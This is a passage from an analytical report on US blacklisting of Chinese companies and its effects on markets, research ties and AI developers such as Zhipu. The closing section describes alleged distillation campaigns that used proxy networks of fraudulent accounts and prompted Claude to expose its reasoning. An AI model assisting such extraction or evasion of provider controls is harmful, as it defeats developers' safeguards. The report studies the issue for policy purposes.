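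American suppliers have also dropped unlisted Chinese customers along with listed ones. Beijing has started to push back. The Wire China reports that in 2026 it used its Blocking Rule for the first time, telling companies to ignore American sanctions on a Chinese oil refinery. A Chinese bank that goes further than American sanctions require may now get into trouble at home.

### What happened when the Pentagon named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD?

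The Section 1260H list restricts little directly, so it is a good test of how a listing works as a warning. On June 8, 2026, the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers, along with the carmaker BYD and dozens of others, but Americans could still buy their shares.

Other American laws increasingly refer to the Pentagon's 1260H list. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may not contract with companies that use lobbyists who also work for a listed company. This gives a lobbying firm with defence contractors among its clients a strong reason to drop a listed client such as Alibaba. Congress can add penalties for listed companies without anyone making a new case against them. Legal experts told the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the listings raised the prospect of limits on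 American investment.

The companies rejected the designation. TheStreet Pro reported that Alibaba said it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" and threatened legal action. MLex's *China pushes back as US military-company list expands to Alibaba, Baidu, NIO* (2026) reports that several companies also said their normal business would not suffer. They would have said this anyway to reassure customers, but investors seem to have mostly agreed. The table combines prices from Fortune (2026) and Liu's *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (2026).

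| Company | US-traded shares, late on June 8 | Hong Kong shares, close on June 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | −1.0% | −1.43% |
| Baidu | −2.1% | +0.52% |
| BYD | −0.7% | +0.40% |
| RoboSense (sensors for cars and robots) | – | −0.83% |
| WuXi AppTec (drug research and manufacturing) | – | −3.7% |

The two columns mostly show the same reaction in different markets, so they shouldn't be added together. The average fall in Hong Kong was 1.0%, or 0.3% without WuXi AppTec. Hong Kong shares were generally weak that day, so the listing probably caused only part of these small falls.

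WuXi AppTec also faced the greatest legal risk. It does much of its business with American drug companies, and Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that a 1260H listing can lead to further restrictions under the BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal business with certain biotechnology companies. One day's prices are weak evidence, but they suggest that investors cared more about the legal consequences than about the accusation.

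The falls may have been small partly because investors already expected the listing. On February 13, the Pentagon had posted a list naming Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, then withdrawn it within minutes. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reports that this "roiled" their shares. Suppose investors then saw a 70% chance that the list would return, and expected a listing to reduce a company's value by 5%. They would have taken 3.5 points off the price before June, leaving only 1.5 for the announcement.

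Investors may also have learned from Tencent, the owner of WeChat. Its Hong Kong shares fell by about 7% in a day when the Pentagon listed it in January 2025, but its business continued much as before. Nigel Peh, a fund manager in Singapore, dismissed the June 2026 listings as "geopolitical posturing" with limited impact on the companies' operations, The Edge Singapore reported. No large customer or shareholder is publicly known to have left Alibaba, Baidu or BYD because of the listing, though an investor could have sold without announcing it.

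### How did investors react to earlier measures?

Economists usually measure such reactions with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return it would normally have had given what the market did. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

For example, suppose a company's shares usually move by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. If the market falls by 1% on the day of a listing and the shares fall by 1.4%, the abnormal return is −0.2%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns for the days around the announcement, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to react.

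Kalyanpur and colleagues used this method to study executive orders from August 2020 that threatened to ban transactions with ByteDance and Tencent. The orders named companies and surprised investors, though they were not listings. The targeted companies performed more than 20% worse than expected. ByteDance's shares don't trade publicly, so the result must depend on very few companies, and unrelated news about Tencent could have affected it a lot. The threat was also much harsher than a 1260H listing.

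Other Chinese companies with shares traded in the United States did not suffer significantly, even if the Chinese state owned them. Kalyanpur and colleagues suggest that investors still expected China's fast-growing companies to be worth the political risk. Legal risk may explain why investors were more selective than American suppliers, which dropped unlisted Chinese customers too. A supplier can break the law by selling to an unlisted company that passes the goods on, whereas a shareholder in that company usually faces no legal risk until the government restricts its shares.

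Investors also seem to expect a listing to benefit some Chinese companies. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, examined suppliers of Chinese companies that BIS put on the Entity List. Over the 11 trading days around the first news of a listing, abnormal returns averaged 3.5% for the Chinese suppliers and −2.7% for the American suppliers. Investors probably expected the Chinese suppliers to take over the Americans' sales.

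The paper is a preliminary draft, and only 74 publicly traded Chinese companies were confirmed suppliers before the listing. Most were identified from records of companies' five largest suppliers or customers, so the result may not apply to smaller ones. But the American figure is close to the 2.5% fall that Crosignani and colleagues found.

### Does a listing help a company at home?

A Chinese bank often can't tell which companies have good technology and which are only good at applying for subsidies. American officials have looked into the companies they list and have no reason to flatter them, so a listing could be useful evidence that a company's technology is good.

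Hu, Cao and Wang (2025) tested a version of this idea and found, according to Albertson and colleagues, that Entity listings made Chinese government subsidies more effective. The listings apparently sent a signal that helped listed companies raise money and encouraged outsiders to supervise them more closely. A subsidy would then achieve more because private lenders added to it and the company found it harder to waste.

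This result has other possible explanations. Subsidies also tend to rise after a listing, so lenders may be responding to the extra government support rather than to Washington's opinion. BIS also doesn't choose companies at random, and the ones it lists might have used subsidies better than other companies even without being listed. A stronger test would compare listed companies with equally promising unlisted ones that received the same subsidies.

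*Sanction Busting or Industry Boosting?* offers more direct evidence that the Chinese government responds to listings. Li, a political scientist at Harvard, collected government and commercial contracts, subsidies and patent records for 270 Chinese companies on the Entity List and 4,655 of their competitors. The competitors had, for example, bid for the same contracts or sold very similar products. Li assumed that a listing affects both the listed company and its competitors, and compared these companies with others in the data that no listing had yet affected.

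Li estimates that the affected companies each received about 14 more government contracts within two years of a listing than they otherwise would have. The government also processed their patent applications about 20% faster. Commercial contracts rose too, which Li interprets as other businesses following the government's lead. The increase in government contracts remained when Li looked only at the listed companies' competitors, so Beijing seems to treat a listing as a reason to support a whole industry. The listed companies did get extra support, with those whose shares are publicly traded receiving about $14.4 million more in subsidies in the three years after a listing.

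Some of the contracts would probably have come without the listings, because Beijing was already trying to make China more self-reliant in many of the technologies that Washington targeted. A listing eventually affected every company in Li's data, so there was no permanently unaffected group for comparison. Other businesses may also have signed contracts because they feared losing their own American suppliers, whatever their government did. And the number of contracts doesn't show their value. Listed companies could win more contracts and still lose revenue, as Albertson and colleagues found they did.

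A 2025 conference poster for *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* also points to the state's role. It reports that patenting improved among listed companies' competitors and Chinese suppliers, with state-owned companies leading the improvement. If mainly private investors were responding to the listings, the gains would probably have been more widespread.

Some Chinese scholars go further and argue that sanctions help their targets. Song and Xiao (2025), in *More Sanctions, More Development*, report that sanctions left the performance of most publicly traded targets largely unaffected. But a company can keep growing and still be smaller than it would have been without sanctions. Publicly traded companies also tend to be large and well connected, so they are more likely than others to get help.

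### Did Chinese consumers rally behind Huawei?

Huawei is the usual example of a listed company that gained patriotic customers. In the third quarter of 2019, a few months after BIS listed it, its smartphone shipments in China were 66% higher than a year earlier and made up 42% of the market, according to the research firm Canalys. Many Chinese internet users publicly supported the company, so patriotism probably explains some of the increase.

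But Huawei also had a commercial reason to sell more phones at home. The listing stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones, which made the phones much less attractive in Europe. Chinese buyers lost little because Google's main services were already blocked in China, so Huawei could move its salespeople and advertising there.

Huawei's share of the Chinese phone market collapsed after the United States cut off its supply of advanced chips in 2020, and recovered only after the company launched phones with new Chinese-made chips in 2023. Sales figures alone can't separate the effect of patriotic loyalty from that of better phones, but the collapse suggests that loyalty helped little when Huawei had too few phones to sell.

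Listed AI developers may get less help from patriotic consumers than Huawei did. Chinese users already had limited access to American chatbots, so a listing would give them little reason to switch. Government agencies and state-owned companies are probably more likely than consumers to favour a listed developer, and they can sign much larger contracts.

### How do listings affect research ties?

Scientific publishers and conferences have also gone further than the law required. In May 2019, soon after BIS listed Huawei, the engineering association IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. IEEE lifted the ban within days, after Chinese scientists protested and the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

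A similar dispute broke out in 2026 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), NeurIPS stated in its new handbook on March 23 that American law required it to reject papers from sanctioned institutions. The Transmitter reported that the policy linked to a Treasury page covering more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies affected. Both are on the Treasury's investment list, which doesn't prohibit reviewing their papers.

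The reaction was much stronger than any a small company could produce if its bank closed its account. Caixin Global (2026) reported that senior researchers resigned from roles at NeurIPS and that the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed. The China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS papers when evaluating researchers. Within days, the organisers had corrected the link, clarified the policy and apologised.

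NeurIPS backed down partly because it had made a legal mistake, but also because it needed its Chinese authors. The Wire China (2026) reported that authors based in China accounted for 40% of the 40,000 articles the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the figure for 2020. An institution has less reason to over-comply when it depends on the people it would exclude and they can respond together.

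The dispute could still have a lasting effect if Chinese researchers send more of their work to conferences in China. The Wire China also reports that the share of papers co-written by Chinese and American researchers has been falling. Listings are only one possible cause, since visa restrictions, the pandemic and American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties also discouraged collaboration. An American can legally do fundamental research with a colleague at a listed university, but may decide against it to avoid having to explain the collaboration to a funding agency.

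Fewer joint papers would slow the exchange of practical knowledge, such as which experiments failed, but would do much less to stop published ideas from spreading. AI researchers usually post their papers online before a conference accepts them, so excluding a Chinese laboratory from NeurIPS would take away some recognition but wouldn't stop it from reading American work or publishing its own.

### When does support at home make up for losses abroad?

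Support at home is more likely to make up for the effects of a listing if the company already sells mainly to Chinese customers. Suppose a listing cuts a company's foreign revenue by a quarter. If the company earns 20% of its revenue abroad, it loses 5% of its total revenue and can replace that by selling about 6% more in China. If it earns 80% abroad, it loses 20% of its total revenue and would have to double its sales in China.

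A Chinese maker of chips or servers that sells to state-owned companies is therefore in a fairly good position. Beijing wants its products, and it may face fewer competitors once American suppliers withdraw. WuXi AppTec is in a much worse position because extra Chinese contracts would not easily replace its American business. A small private company without political connections may be cut off by foreign banks, which have little reason to investigate its case, and get no help from Chinese officials, who may never notice it.

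The size of the company matters too. The extra $14.4 million that Li found would be a large sum for a start-up, but Alibaba takes in about that much revenue every hour. Alibaba and Baidu also earn most of their revenue in China, so they probably have little to gain or lose from a 1260H listing unless Congress attaches harsher penalties to it.

State funding can replace a foreign investor's money fairly easily, but it can't always replace a foreign supplier's products. An AI start-up on the Entity List could raise more from Chinese funds because of its listing and still be unable to buy the servers it wants. How much domestic support helps such a company depends on how good the Chinese alternatives are.

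## Have listed AI developers fallen behind?

Zhipu, the Beijing AI developer now called Z.AI, is probably the best test of whether a listing slows a frontier developer. It builds large general-purpose models, and BIS put it on the Entity List almost two years ago. Zhipu hasn't obviously fallen behind since then. It has released much stronger models, gone public and briefly been worth more than $140 billion. But it has run short of computing power, and it is hard to tell how much the listing contributed.

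### Zhipu's record since January 2025

BIS listed Zhipu and nine related companies on January 16, 2025. In the Federal Register, it accused them of advancing China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", but gave no examples. Zhipu faces somewhat milder restrictions than Huawei because the published entries have no footnote extending the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods, although the Geopolitechs newsletter article *Zhipu AI* reported that Zhipu's entry had one.

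Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would "not materially affect" its business, because it had its own technology for every stage of building a large model. Its statement did not mention chips. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), however, predicted that the listing would damage business confidence as well as international cooperation.

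Zhipu's business grew quickly anyway. A translation of its share prospectus, posted online by saranormous, gives revenue of 190.9 million yuan for the first half of 2025, more than four times that of a year earlier. Research spending rose by 86%, to about 1.6 billion yuan. Because its costs far exceeded its revenue, Zhipu depended on investors, and the blacklisting seems to have deterred few of them. According to Zhang (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist...*, a funding round in 2024 valued the company at just over 20 billion yuan, or $2.7 billion. When Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, it raised about $560 million at a valuation of about $6.6 billion, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale.

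Knowledge Atlas Technology, as Zhipu was then formally called, excluded Americans from that sale in a December 2025 filing that referred to a US rule on outbound investment. That rule restricts many investments in Chinese AI companies, whether or not they are on the Entity List. In July 2026, however, the company offered new shares to large American institutions, according to its *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate*. This was probably possible because the rule exempts shares that already trade publicly. Conventus Law reports that the second sale raised about $4 billion.

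The broker KGI (2026) reports that Zhipu's market value peaked at $144 billion on June 22, 2026, and was about $53 billion in late July. MiniMax, a Chinese rival that is not on the Entity List, was worth about $8.6 billion. It went public a day after Zhipu and had slightly lower revenue in 2025. Investors could have had many reasons to prefer Zhipu, but they evidently did not treat its place on the Entity List as a serious threat.

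Zhipu took the name Z.AI that month, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026). It already used the name as a brand, so there is no reason to think it was hiding. But BIS's 2025 entry lists only "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" as aliases. Unless BIS has updated it, an exporter who searches for "Z.AI" could miss the entry.

Zhipu's models also became more prominent. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, includes a timeline of key open-weight models since 2023. No Zhipu model from before the listing appears on it, but four of the ten models from January 2025 to August 2026 are Zhipu's: GLM-4.5, GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The change is partly due to Zhipu's release policy. Its best model at the time of the listing, GLM-4-Plus, did not have open weights, so it could not have appeared on the timeline.

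### Where does Zhipu get its computing power?

A listing should affect computing power more than any other input. Caixin Global (2025) attributes Zhipu's loss of $329 million in the first half of 2025 to rising development costs, especially for computing. At that rate, the money from Zhipu's first share sale would have lasted about ten months. A summary of the prospectus by saranormous includes heavy dependence on other companies' computing infrastructure among the three main risks.

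That dependence may have protected Zhipu from some of the listing's effects, because the Entity List generally doesn't cover rented computing.

Zhipu has also started using Chinese chips. In January 2026, it released an image generator, GLM-Image, which it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips. When it released GLM-5 the following month, it said the model could run on chips from Huawei and several other Chinese designers. But running a finished model is much easier than training one, and Zhipu has said less about which chips it used to train its largest models.

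Zhipu has not had enough chips of any kind. In January 2026, it limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it lacked the capacity to meet demand. That November, 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, described Chinese developers in general as short of computing power and funding.

Zhipu also missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who blamed part of the delay on American companies' defences against distillation. The same person said the new US rule on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as it plans for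 GLM-5.5.

The rule on rented chips applies to data centres outside China. If it could delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu was probably using American chips in such data centres, or planning to, 22 months after it was added to the Entity List. Zhipu may instead have expected other Chinese developers to lose their overseas computing and compete with it for capacity in China. In either case, the listing had left Zhipu with access to computing that a broader rule could reduce.

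### What happened to the companies listed in 2019?

AI companies that were listed earlier have a longer record. In October 2019, BIS listed SenseTime and Megvii, rivals in facial recognition, and iFlytek, known for speech recognition, over the repression of Muslim minorities in China. Elegant (2019) reported in *The Trump Administration Blacklisted Chinese A.I. Startups* that iFlytek had contingency plans and that its chief executive told staff, "We will not be strangled." Pascale Fung, an AI researcher in Hong Kong, predicted little long-term financial damage, but expected the listings to hurt the companies' image and speed up the development of Chinese chips.

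The three companies have fared differently since then. iFlytek's revenue more than doubled, from about 10 billion yuan in 2019 to 23 billion in 2024, while SenseTime's grew only from about 3.0 billion to 3.8 billion. Megvii was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong when BIS blacklisted it, and Goldman Sachs, one of the banks involved, said it was "evaluating" its role in the sale. Megvii's Hong Kong application lapsed in 2020, and it withdrew a later one in Shanghai in 2024.

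All three companies were added to the Entity List on the same day, so the listing alone can't explain why their results differed so much, though it may have held all of them back. Fung's warning about image seems to fit Megvii best, although investors also had commercial doubts about facial recognition companies, which were losing a lot of money.

None of the three has a model on Lambert's timeline. But Zhipu's prospectus ranks suppliers of large language models in China by 2024 revenue, with Zhipu second. Although it doesn't name the others, the companies in first and fourth place match iFlytek and SenseTime. After five years on the Entity List, both were still competing with Alibaba and Baidu for Chinese customers, even if neither was producing the country's best models.

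Fung's prediction about chips also has some support. When SenseTime released a small model, SenseNova Loop-9B, in November 2026, more than ten chip companies had already adapted their products to run it, according to Yicai's *AI进化速递* (2026). But unlisted Chinese developers have also been moving to Chinese chips, so the 2019 listings were at most one cause.

### How far behind are Chinese models now?

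The capability gap is the number of months by which one group's best models trail another's on common tests. Most recent estimates compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best proprietary ones are American, these estimates are a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched each major open-weight model's score. He used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index uses different tests in different versions, so its 2024 and 2026 scores are not comparable.

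On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026, updated that September) compares open and closed models using estimates from METR, a research organisation, of the length of task a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to these estimates and found that open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also cites an average gap of about four months on an index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from many benchmarks, though Epoch AI's own page gives an average of three months.

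A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long as the lagging model can. The same lag can matter more if progress speeds up. If closed models started doubling every 3.5 months, it would mean tasks about 2.4 times as long.

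The true gap may be longer than these estimates. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on benchmarks with secret questions. Those figures may be out of date, but the difference between them is a reason to treat three months as a rough estimate.

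### Has Zhipu lost ground to its unlisted rivals?

Every Chinese developer faces the country-wide chip controls, so the best comparison for Zhipu is an unlisted one, such as DeepSeek.

yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated lags in much the same way as Raschka, but with the Intelligence Index. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, just before Zhipu's listing, it was 9.8 months behind the first proprietary model with the same score. The lag was 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026.

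A difference-in-differences estimate also requires Zhipu's lag before the listing. The series excludes GLM-4-Plus because it covers only open-weight models, so the table shows results under two assumptions. GLM-4-Plus was probably no better than V3, which would put Zhipu at least 9.8 months behind at the end of 2024.

| Developer | Lag at the end of 2024 | Lag of its 2026 model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
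| DeepSeek | 9.8 months | 2.2 months | −7.6 months |
| Zhipu, if it started level with DeepSeek | 9.8 months (assumed) | 3.4 months | −6.4 months |
| Zhipu, if it started further behind | 14.0 months (assumed) | 3.4 months | −10.6 months |

The estimated effect of the listing is Zhipu's change minus DeepSeek's. If the two companies started level, it is −6.4 − (−7.6), or 1.2 months of extra delay. If Zhipu started 14 months behind, it is −10.6 − (−7.6), or −3.0, which would mean that Zhipu gained three months on DeepSeek after BIS listed Zhipu. The estimated effect is zero if Zhipu started 11 months behind.

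Zhipu compares better with DeepSeek on scores than on lag. yaroslavvb ranked GLM-5.2 as the best open model in June 2026, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 had a longer lag only because proprietary models had also improved by the time it came out. If Zhipu was behind DeepSeek on this index in late 2024 and ahead of it 18 months later, a difference-in-differences on the scores would show a gain for Zhipu, the listed company.

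But the result depends on which rival Zhipu is compared with. Moonshot is not on the Entity List either, and by December 2026 its Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of every other open-weight model, including Zhipu's. If the two companies were about level at the start of 2025, Zhipu has since fallen behind Moonshot.

An extra delay of 1.2 months is also too small to distinguish from luck. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Moonshot's lag changed by about a month between two releases only a few months apart, without any listing.

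Even a large difference would be weak evidence of the listing's effect. BIS listed Zhipu for doing advanced AI research, so it may have picked a company that was about to improve quickly. Zhipu's later success would then make the listing look harmless or even helpful, although Zhipu might have done even better without it.

The companies also had different resources. DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a Chinese hedge fund, which had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale in 2022. Zhipu relied on outside investors, including state-backed funds, and later on the stock market. A $4 billion share sale could easily have affected Zhipu's models more than the blacklisting did.

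### What does a listing add to the chip controls?

Comparing two Chinese developers removes the effect of the country-wide controls only if those controls hurt both companies equally. A company with a stockpile of chips loses less from a ban on new ones, at least for the first few years. If DeepSeek did better than Zhipu for that reason, a simple comparison would count harm from the chip controls as harm from the listing.

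The listing itself denied Zhipu only what it could have obtained as an unlisted Chinese company. The clearest example is Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. Until April 2025, an unlisted Chinese developer could buy H20s without a licence, but Zhipu needed one from the day it was listed and had little chance of getting it. That disadvantage lasted about three months, until the US government required licences for all H20 sales to China.

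BIS introduced case-by-case reviews in January 2026, which presumably widened the difference again, since DeepSeek or Moonshot might get a licence for chips that Zhipu could not buy. Zhipu could also have more trouble buying ordinary American servers, networking equipment and software.

None of this stops Zhipu from using the same chips in someone else's data centre. The listing may therefore have mainly made computing more expensive and less convenient for Zhipu, since renting for years usually costs more than buying and a tenant may have to wait for capacity. Zhipu's shortage of computing power fits this explanation, but unlisted Chinese developers have reported shortages too.

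A reliable estimate would need data on the chips and models of many developers, both listed and unlisted. BIS has listed only a few companies that build large language models, and those companies rarely disclose how much computing power they have.

### Would the gap be larger without the lists?

The effect of the listings is the difference between the present gap of three or four months and the gap that would exist without them, which nobody can observe. The present gap therefore doesn't prove that several years of listings have failed. American restrictions could have delayed Chinese developers by the whole three or four months, if those developers would otherwise have caught up completely, or achieved nothing, if they would have been just as far behind anyway.

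When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, described the company as competing closely with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources". This could mean that computing power matters less than American officials hoped, or that Moonshot would be ahead if it had as many chips as its American rivals.

American open-weight models lag too, so export restrictions are not the only reason for a lag. In early December 2026, the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and faces no American limit on buying chips. A developer's position also depends on its staff, its methods and how much it chooses to spend on a particular model.

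Even if the restrictions as a whole have widened the gap, the lists may have contributed little. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which produced several of China's strongest models, are not on the Entity List. Listing Zhipu can affect the national gap only if Zhipu would otherwise have built the best Chinese model, or if the listing also slowed its unlisted rivals.

### What would losing overseas computing do?

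The new rule on rented chips could have a much larger effect. The Business Times reports that Moonshot normally expects about six months between major releases, but that the gap could grow to twelve months or more if the company loses all access to overseas computing. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article based on several news reports, says that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. On the longer schedule, its successor, Kimi K4, would not arrive until mid-2027.

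Slower releases would widen the gap even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as the last. On Raschka's measure, a model falls one more day behind every day after its release. Suppose that each new Moonshot model is 64 days behind when it comes out, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was:

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases

Moonshot's average lag is 64 + 91, or 155 days, if it releases a model every six months, and 64 + 182, or 246 days, if it releases one every twelve months, a difference of about three months. The gap between China and the United States would grow by less than that if other Chinese developers released good models between Moonshot's releases. It could grow by more if the shortage also made each new model weaker.

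Reuters attributed Moonshot's estimate to unnamed sources, and the estimate is for a complete loss of access. The rule still allows data centres to provide smaller amounts of computing power to Chinese companies without a licence, and some operators may get licences or evade the rule. Moonshot could also improve its methods or find more chips in China, as Zhipu has tried to do. But Moonshot knows better than outsiders how much of its training happens abroad, and it has little obvious reason to tell customers and investors that its next model will be late.

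The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the new restrictions as a threat to China's AI developers as a group. If Moonshot's estimate is even roughly right, a rule that names no companies could delay an unlisted developer by more than the 1.2 months Zhipu might have lost to DeepSeek since being listed.

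## Does naming companies accused of copying models stop the copying?

Chinese developers short of chips can save computing power by training on the answers of stronger American models. In 2026, several US government agencies and Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, and members of Congress proposed a public list of offenders. If the accusations are true, naming the companies has not stopped the copying. Nobody has tested whether naming would work better if it carried serious penalties.

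### What does a model learn from another model's answers?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a stronger model, called the teacher, and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model, the student, to give higher probabilities to the tokens in the remaining answers.

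Suppose the teacher model solves an equation by factoring it, and the student model gives that step a probability of 10%. Training reduces −ln(p), where p is the student's probability for the teacher's next token. If p rises from 10% to 60%, −ln(p) falls from 2.3 to 0.5. After many thousands of such examples, the student is more likely to factor an equation it has never seen.

The teacher model's reasoning is usually more useful than its final answer because it shows the student model how to reach that answer, so developers often hide some of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produced training examples in bulk.

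A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Anthropic says that copiers use Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks, and that DeepSeek also had it grade answers. But *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes some disagreement about how much this helps. It says that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with the student's earlier training, and that distillation may not assist reinforcement learning. Training on copied answers is probably a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, though copied tasks and grades could make reinforcement learning cheaper.

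Distillation doesn't give the student's developer the teacher's parameters, its training code or the chips to run a large model. It also replaces little of the initial training. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, the most of any company. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of output, which is a guess, MiniMax collected 26 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost 600 times as many. Distilled data is more likely to replace the smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples that developers use later in training.

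The data would be cheap. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good model in 2025, MiniMax's 26 billion tokens would cost $390,000. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cost $4,500, although so few exchanges probably wouldn't improve a model much.

Copying also can't start until the model being copied is available. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, says China might choose to stay six to 12 months behind at 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake the United States. Distillation could help China stay close behind, but taking the lead would require other methods.

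### Why doesn't a listing cut off the queries?

Adding a company to the Entity List restricts exports to it, but an answer from a model on an American server generally doesn't count as an export. Even if it did, a listing would mostly forbid sales that developers already refuse to make. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

The accused companies allegedly buy access through proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts registered under other names. Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, which mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Checking customers against a blacklist doesn't help much when an accused company such as Moonshot doesn't sign up under its own name.

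A listing could still reduce copying indirectly. Anthropic argues that copying at scale requires advanced chips, which a listed company may find harder to get. But country-wide controls already restrict the best chips, and a company short of chips has more reason to copy.

### Who accused whom in 2026?

| Date | Accuser | Accused |
|---|---|---|
| February 23 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
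| April 23 | White House science office | Foreign entities, mainly in China |
| July 22 | Michael Kratsios, head of that office | Moonshot |
| September | Three US security agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI |
| September 30 | OpenAI | Moonshot |

Anthropic said in February that the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month, and OpenAI named DeepSeek in a disclosure to a House committee.

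ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that Kratsios, in the April memorandum, accused foreign groups of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. He promised to share information with American developers and to "explore" ways to hold those groups accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies Anthropic had named.

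The September advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), went furthest in its accusations, calling distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. The advisory imposed no restrictions on the companies, and Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, was already on the Entity List.

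### Did Zhipu stop after BIS listed it?

The three agencies allege that Zhipu, which BIS had listed in January 2025, had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

Zhipu can't have started copying GPT-5.5 until at least 11 months after BIS listed the company, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. GPT-5.5 was out by early May 2026, when IAPS's follow-up memo, also called *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), discussed the model's hacking abilities.

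If the allegation is true, the listing didn't stop Zhipu from querying American models. That would be unsurprising, since the listing didn't legally restrict those queries. The case is weak evidence about deterrence, because BIS listed Zhipu for supporting China's military modernisation, not for distillation. Zhipu also had less to lose than an unlisted company, because it had already suffered most of the consequences of being listed.

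The check can't show whether the listing changed how much Zhipu copied. Zhipu might have copied more if BIS had not listed it, or less if chips had been easier to buy. The other five companies can't serve as a comparison group because the agencies named only companies they believed had distilled American models.

### Did Moonshot stop after Anthropic named it?

Moonshot is a better test of whether naming stops copying, because Anthropic accused it in February of the same conduct that the agencies described in September. The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

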